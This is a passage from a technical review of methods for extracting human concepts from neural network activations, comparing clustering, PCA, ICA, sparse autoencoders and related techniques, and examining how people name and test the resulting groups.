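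Principal component analysis (PCA) recovers the concepts if their scores are uncorrelated, their variances differ, and the layer represents them in perpendicular directions. The example with 400 photographs meets these conditions when stripes shift the activation by 3 and grass by 1. PCA then finds both concepts, whereas k-means with two groups finds only stripes.

If both shifts are 1, the variances are equal and PCA cannot distinguish the right pair of directions from any other perpendicular pair. With even a slight correlation between stripes and grass, it returns "stripes plus grass" and "stripes minus grass", each 45 degrees away from both concepts. Leemann and colleagues consider perpendicular directions unlikely in real networks anyway.

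**Independent component analysis** (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. It requires the concepts' scores to be independent and at most one of them to be normally distributed, but the concepts' directions need not be perpendicular and their variances may be equal. Yes-or-no concepts are never normally distributed, so ICA can solve the version in which both shifts are 1.

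Independence is harder to satisfy. Leemann and colleagues give the example of an image network that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. They also tested ICA on a small classifier for artificial pictures of shapes in a room. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well each direction matches a single concept, ICA scored 0.65 without correlations and 0.31 when two colours in the pictures were strongly correlated.

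**Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA)** is one of two methods that Leemann and colleagues developed for concepts that depend on one another. It uses how concepts change an image, not how often they occur together, and looks for directions whose scores depend on separate pixels. In any given picture, small changes to different concepts must affect different pixels, as changes to a bird's beak and tail usually do. Stripes and fur colour break this condition because both affect the same coat, and nightfall breaks it because it changes every pixel. The network must also not respond to changes that none of the concepts could cause.

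**Independent mechanism analysis** (IMA) lets concepts affect the same pixels if their effects, written as lists of pixel changes, are perpendicular. The colour, width and height of a bar in a simple drawing can meet this condition. Nightfall and a shadow violate it because both darken the pixels in the shadow. The relative strength of the effects must also differ between at least two pictures. Otherwise, as Leemann and colleagues explain, IMA could not distinguish a sky split into left and right halves from one split into upper and lower halves.

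DMA and IMA both depend on small changes, so they are better suited to a concept like beak length than to one that is simply present or absent. When artificial drawings of bars met the conditions of only one method, that method recovered the concepts perfectly and the other failed. In twelve more realistic tests on the pictures of shapes, each with two correlated concepts, DMA gave the best match in eleven, but its scores ranged from only 0.51 to 0.75. Leemann and colleagues note that a perfect score is usually impossible in these tests because the networks represent some concepts non-linearly.

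They also applied DMA to a network trained on the bird photographs in CUB. One of its directions ran from black birds to white ones, but they could not check whether the recovery was exact, because nobody knows the true scores for real photographs. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly meet their conditions. Their proofs still show that when clustering fails on overlapping concepts, the failure is not evidence that the concepts are missing from the activations.

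### Why names cannot repair a merged group

Someone who inspects the groups afterwards can correct some errors but not others. If an algorithm returns the four pure sets of 100 photographs, a person can combine the two that show grass to get an exact group. If it returns two groups divided by stripes, half of each group shows grass, and renaming the groups can't separate those photographs from the rest. The person would have to sort the photographs by hand or go back to the activations.

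In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in models that predict concepts from an image and then apply logical rules to them. Such a model can give correct answers while using its concepts wrongly. For example, it may treat pedestrians as red lights, since a car has to stop for both. Some researchers try to fix this by renaming the learned concepts to match labelled ones. Marconato and colleagues point out that renaming works if the model has swapped two digits, but cannot work if it gives both digits the same label.

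This is a reason to make groups too small rather than too large, and it supports Bäuerle and colleagues' choice to keep the leaves of the tree. The drawback is that someone then has to combine the small groups. With ten independent concepts that each appear in half of the photographs, a person would have to find and combine 512 groups to recover just one concept.

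## How much of the known concepts is recovered

The figure of 512 groups for a single concept came from ten idealised concepts that occur independently. To find out how closely real groups match real concepts, researchers take inputs that people have labelled, run an extraction method on them without the labels, and check how many of the labelled concepts the method recovers.

### Scoring the best match

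An extraction method returns groups without names, so the researcher compares each labelled concept with every group and scores the one that fits best. Four scores are common:

- F1 combines purity *P* and recall *R* into 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The group of 60 photographs in the ten-animal example, with a purity of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60, has an F1 of 0.72.
- Average precision suits methods that give each input a graded value. The researcher ranks the inputs by this value, computes the purity of the list down to each input that has the concept, and averages the results. If the only three striped photographs rank first, second and fifth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.87.
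- Purity at *k* is the purity of the *k* inputs with the highest values. It takes no account of recall.
- Coverage is the share of labelled concepts whose best match reaches a chosen average precision.

In practice, all of these scores are above zero even when no concept has been recovered. A group that contains the whole collection has an F1 of 0.67 for any concept that half of the inputs have. Choosing the best of many groups also inflates the score when there are few inputs. Suppose five of 20 photographs are striped, and each photograph has a one-in-four chance of being placed in each of 16,384 random groups. The chance that at least one group contains exactly the five striped photographs is about one in five. With 100 photographs, the chance is negligible, but careful studies still choose the best group on one set of inputs and score it on another.

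A more basic problem is that the scoring is circular, because it treats human labels as the truth when they are only approximate. If 10% of the labelled positives lack the concept and the labels miss 10% of the inputs that have it, even a group that matches the concept exactly gets a purity and a recall of only 0.90. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling error involving two butterfly species that look almost identical. One of the extracted features responded to the shape of the rays on the hindwing. The image labelled *Heliconius melpomene* that activated it most turned out to show *Heliconius erato*. A score based on the labels would have counted this image against the feature.

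Also, only labelled concepts can count as recovered, so a group of wet pavements does not count if nobody labelled wet pavement. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on annotations limits what they can conclude about unannotated data.

### Images with known concepts

Generated images, like those in Elements, avoid labelling errors. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test with such images, each containing up to 15 shapes in random colours. Only five of the shapes affected the answers the network had to learn. Each extraction method returned five concepts. For each concept, 20 people looked at the ten closest image patches and chose the shape the patches had in common.

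Participants named all five relevant shapes with the method that Yeh and colleagues proposed, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.75 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE. Those who saw the k-means groups still agreed with the majority on an average of 4.75 of the five groups, so they often agreed on a shape that was not one of the missing relevant shapes. Agreement about a group's name is therefore weak evidence that the method has found the right set of concepts. But some of these "wrong" groups may have accurately shown what the layer represents, since a layer can represent a shape that does not affect the answer.

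Yeh and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no concept labels. They replace a layer's activation with its concept scores, train a small network to turn these back into an activation, and let the later layers make their prediction:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts found by Yeh and colleagues' method reached a completeness of 0.97. The method searches for concepts that maximise this score, which gives it an advantage when methods are compared on completeness. Completeness also differs from the share of concepts recovered. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network whose answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so the completeness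 is 0.

Generated data can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in practice. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) applied k-means to the activations of Llama 3.2 Vision, a model that processes images and text. The best clusters detected shapes and colours with an F1 above 0.99 on CLEVR, a set of generated pictures that each show one sphere, cylinder or cube in one of three colours. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the same method reached an F1 of 0.73.

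### Letting one input have several parts

Factorisation methods do not force each input into a single group. They describe each activation *h* as a sum of fixed directions, called parts, in different amounts:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Here *d*₁ is the first part and *z*₁ is how much of it the activation contains. K-means also fits this description, but one amount is 1 and all the others are 0, so each activation is approximated by a single cluster centre. PCA uses perpendicular parts and allows positive and negative amounts. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) allows any parts but only amounts of 0 or more, where 0 means the concept is absent. The activation for a zebra on grass can contain a large amount of both a "striped" part and a "grass" part, so it can belong to both groups.

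A sparse autoencoder also forbids negative amounts, and it usually has many more parts than the layer has units. In the version that Beattie and colleagues use as their starting point, the amounts *z* and the rebuilt activation *ĥ* are

*z* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *c*) + *b*) and *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the columns of *D* are the parts. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce

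‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₘ*).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps most amounts at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active parts. Each part has a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the parts.

This loss has no term for concepts. Researchers who use it hope that if a short list of parts reconstructs many activations well, those parts will also be properties that people recognise.

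### Clusters and parts on the same photographs

Beattie and colleagues compared these methods on DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. DINOv3 divides each photograph into 256 patches and computes an activation of 1,024 numbers for each. They fitted every method to patches from ImageNet and then tested it on ADE20K. K-means had 16,384 clusters, and the sparse autoencoders had 16,384 parts. They measured purity on the 16 patches with the highest values for a part. Coverage is the share of 151 ADE20K classes for which at least one part reaches an average precision of 0.3.

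| Method | Active parts per patch | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 379 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 6.5 | 0.808 | 40.5% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder with TopK | 64 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

The k-means clusters were purer than the parts of the basic sparse autoencoder, but they covered only about four classes, while the autoencoder's parts covered about 40. The best cluster for "person" responded to roads. K-means may divide each class into many small, uniform pieces, which would explain both the high purity and the low coverage.

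The number of clusters probably explains much of this result. Suppose that all 16,384 clusters are the same size and each patch counts only towards its own cluster. A cluster's average precision is then roughly its purity times its recall, so it needs a recall of at least about 0.3 to cover a class. This is possible only if the class makes up no more than about one in 4,900 patches, or one patch in every 19 photographs. Real clusters vary in size, which is presumably why k-means covered any classes at all. Beattie and colleagues report k-means results only for 16,384 clusters, so it is unclear how well a few hundred larger clusters would have done.

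The autoencoder's 379 active parts per patch explain less of the gap than one might expect. PCA and SemiNMF also used hundreds of parts per patch, yet each covered only 12 classes. A Matryoshka autoencoder covered about 61 classes with an average of 6.5 active parts per patch. It must also rebuild the activation from just the first few parts in its list, which encourages those parts to represent general properties. Allowing more than one part per patch therefore seems to matter, but beyond that, how general the parts are seems to matter more than how many are active.

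PCA was also at a disadvantage because each class could be matched with the best of only 256 components, compared with 16,384 for the autoencoder.

Even the best method's groups are far from exact. A yes-or-no group with purity and recall both at 0.55 has an average precision of about 0.3, which is enough for its class to count as covered. On this measure, where an exact group would score 1, the mean over all classes was 0.03 for k-means, 0.22 for the basic autoencoder and 0.39 for the Matryoshka autoencoder with TopK.

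Reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to how many classes a method would find. The Matryoshka autoencoder without TopK reconstructed the activations less accurately than k-means did, but covered about 15 times as many classes. Coverage also depended heavily on the network and layer. With the same kind of autoencoder, it was 57.6% for DINOv3 and 9.2% for Perception Encoder, a network trained on images and text together. In the smallest DINOv3 model, coverage rose from 5.3% at the seventh layer to 24.5% at the twelfth and last. A method may therefore miss a concept because the chosen layer represents it weakly, or not as a single direction.

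Common concepts were easier to recover. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on 56,300 fish images and tested them on ten body parts that people had marked in other images. Seven of the ten reached an average precision of 0.3, but body parts that appeared in few patches scored much lower than those that appeared in many.

### Detecting a concept and finding all of it

Beattie and colleagues scored individual patches. Goldberg and colleagues mainly addressed the easier question of whether a concept appears anywhere in an image or text. They started with concept directions computed from labels and scored every token (an image patch or a piece of text) by how far its activation points along the concept's direction.

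Most tokens that belong to a concept did not score clearly higher than tokens from pictures without it. For materials in OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labelled materials, Goldberg and colleagues set a threshold that only 2% of tokens from pictures without the material exceeded. Even at the best layer, on average only about 40% of the material's own tokens exceeded it. A person could therefore not use the scores to tell most patches of a wooden table from patches in pictures without wood.

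However, most pictures that showed a material had at least one token above this level. Goldberg and colleagues therefore judged each picture by its highest-scoring token. This requires a stricter cut-off. If 2% of unrelated tokens exceed the level and a picture has 256 independent patches, more than 99% of pictures without the material will contain at least one false alarm. In their tests, detection was usually best when only 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed the cut-off, so the method can detect that a picture contains wood while missing at least 90% of the wooden patches.

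Goldberg and colleagues trace this pattern to attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They prove that a head that both responds to a concept direction and writes along it can widen the gaps between the highest scores faster than the gaps between ordinary ones. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing such heads shrank the gap between top-scoring and typical tokens more than removing random heads did.

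The F1 scores for detection were as follows, averaged over concepts with more weight on common ones:

| Collection | Labelled directions | K-means centres | Sparse autoencoder parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| PERSUADE (arguments in student essays) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
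| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in online comments) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The labelled directions use the same kind of labels as the scoring, so they show roughly how well any single direction can do with this model and these labels. K-means scores ten points below them on COCO but only two or three points below on Pascal, OpenSurfaces, PERSUADE and El Capitan. On GoEmotions, most of the shortfall from a perfect score is not due to clustering, since the labelled directions reach only 0.45. The model may represent emotions less clearly than objects, or the annotators may have disagreed about whether a comment shows annoyance or disapproval. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Their baseline is also above zero, since judging each COCO picture by one random token still gave an F1 of 0.41 with the labelled directions.

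K-means does far better here than in the ADE20K test, partly because Goldberg and colleagues use 1,000 clusters instead of 16,384 and treat each cluster's centre as a direction. Every token gets a graded score for every centre, so a token can score highly for several clusters at once. A researcher who already has clusters can score tokens this way without running a new method.

The autoencoder column is not a fair comparison. Goldberg and colleagues used existing autoencoders, each trained on a single layer of CLIP (for images) or Gemma (for text). For the other two columns, they used Llama and chose the best layer for each concept. The autoencoders' lower scores may therefore reflect the model or the layer.

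### Three ways in which sparse autoencoders go wrong

An autoencoder's parts can overlap, but they are still approximate. Beattie and colleagues name splitting, absorption and instability as known problems.

Splitting occurs when one concept is spread over several narrower parts. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond SAEs*, where they apply ConSDL, their own relative of the sparse autoencoder, to the image model CLIP. With a list of 3,072 parts, one part responded to golden retrievers. With four times as many, six parts resembled it, and they responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Each of the six may be accurate, but someone who labels only one of them "golden retriever" will miss many of the dogs. Two standard autoencoders kept almost the same retriever part at both sizes, so a longer list does not always split a concept.

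In absorption, the part for a general concept fails to respond to some examples because a part for a more specific concept already covers them. The term comes from Chanin and colleagues' *A is for absorption* (2024), and the penalty on active parts shows how absorption can arise. Suppose a zebra's activation is the sum of a "striped" vector and a "zebra" vector, which are perpendicular and of length 1. An autoencoder with a separate part for each vector must activate both by an amount of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single part that points halfway between the two vectors can rebuild the same activation with an amount of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "zebra" part that includes the stripes, while the "striped" part stays at zero for zebras but still responds to cushions and tiles. Everything in the "striped" group is striped, so its purity is perfect, but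 if 40 of the 90 striped photographs show zebras, its recall is at most 0.56.

Two training runs on the same data can give different parts, because training begins from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose reported this instability in 2025, and in the same year Leask and colleagues argued in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* that the parts are not a uniquely correct set. Choi and colleagues measured the instability on CLIP and found that only about 4,000 of a standard autoencoder's 12,288 parts had close counterparts (a cosine above 0.7) in other runs. Some of the unstable parts from another type of autoencoder responded to unrelated images in different runs. A researcher who finds an interesting part in one run should therefore check that it appears in another.

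### Whether more stable parts are better ones

Choi and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder's encoder was partly responsible, because it estimates all the amounts in a single step. ConSDL instead searches for the best amounts for each input separately. It then corrects for the penalty, which shrinks these amounts. It also discourages parts that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

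The first test of the methods used artificial activations of 768 numbers. Each activation was a sum of about 60 known directions in different amounts. When there were 3,072 directions in total, all equally common, a standard autoencoder recovered them with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The amounts it assigned to them had a correlation of 0.83 with the true amounts. Searching for better amounts while keeping the learned directions fixed raised this correlation to about 0.98, so the encoder was losing information.

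With 12,288 directions, the average cosine fell to 0.37 for the standard autoencoder and 0.18 for a TopK autoencoder. A random direction in this space would have a cosine of about 0.14 with the closest of the 12,288 true ones, so the TopK autoencoder did little better than chance. ConSDL recovered the directions and amounts almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those in which some directions were much rarer than others. The data is therefore unlikely to have caused the failures, at least when activations are sums of a few directions.

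Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so Choi and colleagues measured how well different runs agreed. Across four image and language models, the parts from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their amounts had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are about 18% and 36% higher than the averages for six types of autoencoder. On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 parts had close counterparts in other runs, more than twice as many as for the standard autoencoder.

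In the artificial data, methods that agreed more between runs also recovered the true directions better. But agreement does not guarantee recovery, because PCA gives essentially the same directions every time and covered only 7.9% of the ADE20K classes. Choi and colleagues tested how well the single most useful part could identify labelled image classes. ConSDL's average precision was 0.52 on CLIP and 0.44 on DINOv2, compared with 0.49 and 0.45 for the best autoencoder. With five parts instead of one, ConSDL was slightly behind the best autoencoder on both models. ConSDL makes results easier to reproduce, but there is little evidence so far that it recovers more of the labelled concepts.

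Agreement on real activations was also lower than on artificial ones. Choi and colleagues suggest this may be because real networks contain more concepts, because some of these are rarer, or because activations are not sums of a few directions. The models they tested were fairly small, and ConSDL takes more computation to train than a standard autoencoder.

### Concepts with many members

A concept such as "animal" has many members, and a single direction may not capture all of them. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years) in four language models. Each method returns a region of activation space, which may be a line, a flat surface, a cloud or a curve. The researchers pick random points in the region, move the model's activation towards each point while it answers an unrelated request,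 and read the answer.

They measure two properties, which correspond to purity and recall. Exclusivity is high if the text mentions the intended concept clearly and naturally. Completeness is high if the texts together mention a wide and even mix of members, such as birds and reptiles as well as mammals. Both scores run from 0 to 2. For Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, the averages over the concepts included:

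| Method | Exclusivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat region based on differences between members | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| Mixture of clouds | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| Random directions around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| One direction from a difference of averages | 0.63 | 1.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder parts | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| Asking the model to mention the concept | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The third row is a useful baseline because it uses only the average activation of the concept's examples. It still beat the single direction and the autoencoder on both scores. This is encouraging for clustering, since a cluster's centre is also an average. But the baseline did much worse in the three larger models, so the average alone is often not enough.

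The autoencoder's score depends partly on where Appapogu and colleagues centred its region. They picked points around zero for the autoencoder but around the concept's average for the flat regions. When they tried both options for the flat regions, the average gave much better results. The autoencoder might therefore also have scored higher with a region centred on the average.

These scores do not require matching groups to a fixed set of labelled inputs, but they still depend on human categories and on another language model, which judges the texts and sometimes disagrees with people. Completeness measures how varied the mentioned animals are, whereas recall would measure what share of all animals the region contains. In the larger models, asking for the concept scored better overall than any extraction method. This comparison is useful for someone who wants to control a model's output,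 but asking does not show where in the activations the concept lies.

Days of the week are also hard to recover as a single concept, because their activations tend to form a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around it. A direction from the centre towards Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday 62% of Monday's score, so a cut-off can still isolate Monday. But the directions towards the seven days add up to zero, so no direction in the circle's plane represents "day of the week" in general. An autoencoder can cover the circle with several features that each respond to a few neighbouring days, so any one feature has low recall for the whole concept.

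Appapogu and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve through the average activations of the days. On the overall score, which combines exclusivity and completeness with how fluent and relevant the text is, the curve reached 1.93 in the largest Gemma model, compared with 1.84 for the best flat region and 1.31 for autoencoder parts. The curve and the best flat region were almost equal in Qwen 3.5, at 1.73 and 1.72, and the curve was worse in Llama 3.1, at 1.71 compared with 1.81. Fitting the curve also requires knowing the order of the days, and its score fell in all three models when some days were missing from the examples. For this concept, ignoring the curvature lowers the score only a little if the flat region has the right centre, and using individual autoencoder parts lowers it much more.

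## How people read extracted groups

Researchers can test how well a method works by comparing its groups with labelled concepts, but they usually have no labels when exploring a network. Someone then has to look at each group and decide what its members have in common. Their answer depends on which members the tool displays and on how readily people see patterns.

### Browsing groups and following one photograph

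Bäuerle and colleagues built a tool with three views for inspecting their groups. The first lists a layer's groups, each with a few representative images. It sorts both the groups and the members within each group by stability, with the most stable first. The second shows groups from different layers or networks side by side, with all their members and the range of values that each unit takes. The third shows every group that contains a given image, from early layers to late ones.

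In the image network ResNet50, for example, a photograph of a moving van belonged first to a group of objects in nature, then to one of vehicles, and finally to one of moving vans. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, images of dogs belonged first to "animals", then to "animal heads", and finally to "dog". The last group also contained a bird and a horse that the network had misclassified as dogs. The viewer marks such errors with an icon.

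With these views, a person can spot members that do not belong and groups that show the same thing. Missing members are harder to find. If an image disappears from the third view at one layer, the layer may not represent what the image shows, or HDBSCAN may have left the image ungrouped. Because the list is sorted by stability, someone who looks only at the top sees the groups most likely to be clean.

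The viewer's clearest success was a group of people holding fish, which came from a late layer of ResNet50 V2. In the prediction layer, some of the groups for kinds of fish also contained only people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues then found that almost all of ImageNet's training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, showed a person holding the catch. Other researchers had already reported this, which confirms that the groups reflected a real flaw in the data.

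An approximate group was good enough here because the conclusion was about the photographs, and anyone can check it by looking at them. A few unrelated photographs in the group, or a few anglers missing from it, would not have changed the conclusion. Whether the network recognises tench by the angler is a separate question, and Bäuerle and colleagues raise it only as a possibility. They also suggest that if an expected concept has no group, the data may lack examples of it. That inference is weaker, because the clustering settings can also cause a group to be missing.

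### Tools for changing and testing groups

*ConceptExplainer* lets people reorganise the groups. It applies ACE to many ImageNet classes, which gave 1,211 groups for 143 classes. It then clusters them again, so that snow behind huskies and snow behind wolves can be grouped together. Users can write notes on the clusters, change the number of groups, or switch to another clustering algorithm. This helps with duplicates and groups that are too broad or too narrow. For stray members, *ConceptExplainer* describes an earlier tool for experts, ConceptExtract, in which users refine a concept's set of images by hand.

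Ten people without expertise in deep learning tried *ConceptExplainer* for an average of 86 minutes. A couple of them noticed, without prompting, that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed real tigers. As with the tench, people could confirm this flaw in the data by eye. But some participants got stuck on groups with no recognisable pattern. Others could not explain what they saw, such as why the letters "police" counted against the class "police van". The study reports ratings and comments, so it does not show how often people interpreted the groups correctly.

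Newer tools let people test a part's name as well as read it. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 2. The autoencoders have 16,384 parts for each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total, and another language model wrote a name for each part. The user types in a concept, and the tool finds parts with similar names. For a chosen part, it then ranks sample texts in two ways, by how strongly they activate the part and by how closely they match its name.

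Disagreements between the two rankings reveal errors in the name. One part was named "references to plants and plant-related topics", but a text that strongly activated it matched the name poorly because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The part was therefore responding at least partly to the word itself. A text that matches the name but barely activates the part can reveal members that the part misses, which a grid of the most typical examples cannot show.

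Users can also enter their own sentences. In one example, a part that seemed to represent superheroes responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong, so the user concluded that it represented characters from entertainment franchises. Finally, users can strengthen or weaken a part while the model writes and see whether the text changes as the name suggests. Twelve computer science students gave every component an average rating above 4 out of 5. One of their tasks was to find the part most relevant to "negative emotions", but the results do not include how many students found a suitable one.

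Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, address the risk of seeing patterns that are due to chance. Their dashboard starts from labelled concepts and calculates two scores for every pair of a unit and a concept. Saliency measures how much the unit's value reveals about whether the concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the concept's share of the unit's total saliency:

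selectivity = saliency for this concept / sum of saliencies for all concepts

The tool shuffles the labels many times to estimate the scores expected by chance, and by default it shows only pairs that score clearly higher. Knauer and colleagues tested it on TabPFN, a network for tabular data, using hospital emergency records with diagnoses as concepts. Fewer than 1% of the units were significantly salient and selective for a specific concept.

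Selectivity depends on which concepts are on the list. If a unit has a saliency of 0.20 for "striped" and 0.05 for each of three other concepts, its selectivity for "striped" is 0.57. Adding "grass", which also has a saliency of 0.20, lowers this to 0.36, although the unit has not changed. Readers can therefore use the dashboard to correct a false impression that a unit responds to a labelled concept, but not to discover that it responds just as well to something nobody labelled.

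### Whether people agree on names

Bäuerle and colleagues sent eight machine learning practitioners the groups from several of their figures, without the names, and asked for a short title for each. They call the study informal and report high agreement. For one group of handwritten digits, the answers were along the lines of "straight line" or "straight one". These similar names describe different sets, since the stem of a 4 can also be a straight line. A group of upright 1s has a purity of 1.00 under either name, but its recall is lower for "straight line". The practitioners saw only groups selected for publication, which were probably clearer than average.

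Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's groups more formally, with 30 participants. In an intruder test, each participant saw six image segments and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand, compared with 17% for random guessing. Participants also compared four segments from one group with four random segments from the same class, and chose the group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time.

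The names people gave varied more. Of the participants, 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym, and the two most frequent words covered 77% of descriptions. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". As with the straight lines, both answers fit the examples but describe different concepts.

Intruder tests are harder when the intruder resembles the other examples. *CRAFT* (2022), another method for extracting concepts from images, took the intruder from a different concept of the same class. Participants found it among five image crops only 61–70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), participants judged labels others had given. They agreed less often about concepts from dog breeds because they differed on which animal the segments showed.

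These tests mainly measure the purity of a few examples. ACE kept only the 40 segments nearest to each group's centre before the test, so its near-perfect score doesn't cover the thousands of segments it discarded. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) showed people a concept's three most strongly activating examples and a summary, then asked them to rate how consistent and clear the concept was. The summary may suggest a meaning that people would not have found themselves.

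### Why agreement is weak evidence about the network

If people agree on a name for a group, its members look alike to them, but the network may treat those members as similar for a different reason. The photographs of anglers all show a fish, a person, hands and daylight, and often water. Thirty people would probably all mention the person and the fish, because people tend to notice those first. But the same group could form if the layer responded to skin next to shiny scales, or to a blurred green background. Asking more people does not help decide between these explanations, because they tend to notice the same things. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that a concept people agree on may not reflect what the model responds to.

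People may also have information that the network lacked. In ACE's naming test, participants saw each segment together with the photograph it came from, but the network had received only the segment, enlarged and surrounded by grey. A person can recognise a dark curved patch as a tyre because the rest of the van is visible, while the network may have treated it like any other dark curve. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues criticise this processing because it distorts the segments and adds noise. They argue that methods often favour concepts that people understand over faithful measurements of what matters to the model, or the reverse.

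Even a correct name for what a layer represents leaves open whether the later layers use it.

### One unit with three apparent meanings

A name that fits a unit's top inputs in one collection can fail to fit those in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave a unit of the final layer its highest values. For unit 221, three of these lists each seem to show a clear meaning when read alone. The top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described events such as an air battle. Those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card.

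Bolukbasi and colleagues judged lists of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some lists contained the sentences with the highest values for a unit, some contained those with the highest values along a random direction, and some contained random sentences. Two annotators read each list and noted any property that several sentences shared.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
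|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. More worryingly, people found patterns just as often in random directions, which there is no reason to expect to represent concepts. Finding a pattern in the top examples is therefore almost no evidence that a direction represents a concept.

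Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar activations, so the ten furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, which a linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so the top ten come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

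Some patterns held more widely. Within a single collection, in 23–30% of the pairs of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's value rose. Chance would produce about 1.7%. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, and about 1.6% showed it in the same direction each time. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT has some directions with a general meaning. But most of the trends within one collection did not carry over to all the others.

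Clusters are less prone to this illusion than directions are. If a clustering algorithm groups questions about songs together, those questions do have similar activations, and "questions about songs" describes them accurately. The error arises if someone treats that name as the meaning of a unit, or turns the group's centre into a direction and applies it to novels without checking the results.

### Whether people draw correct conclusions

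Most studies of naming have no correct answer to check the names against. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) created one by asking people to predict where a network makes mistakes. They used an image network trained to detect objects in COCO photographs, and two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, that search for groups of similar images with many errors. For comparison, they included a third set of groups made up of randomly chosen errors.

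Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of photographs. Each group contained one kind of object, such as giraffes or broccoli, and the students saw its top 20 images. For every group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on and marked the images that fitted the description, which produced 180 hypotheses.

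Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 new photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 hypotheses, of which 51% were correct.

| Groups from | Correct hypotheses | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
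|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The groups from both algorithms were easier to describe than random errors, and more of their images fitted the descriptions. PlaneSpot's groups fitted their descriptions as well as Domino's did, but led to far fewer correct hypotheses. Across the two algorithms, the number of images that fitted the description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

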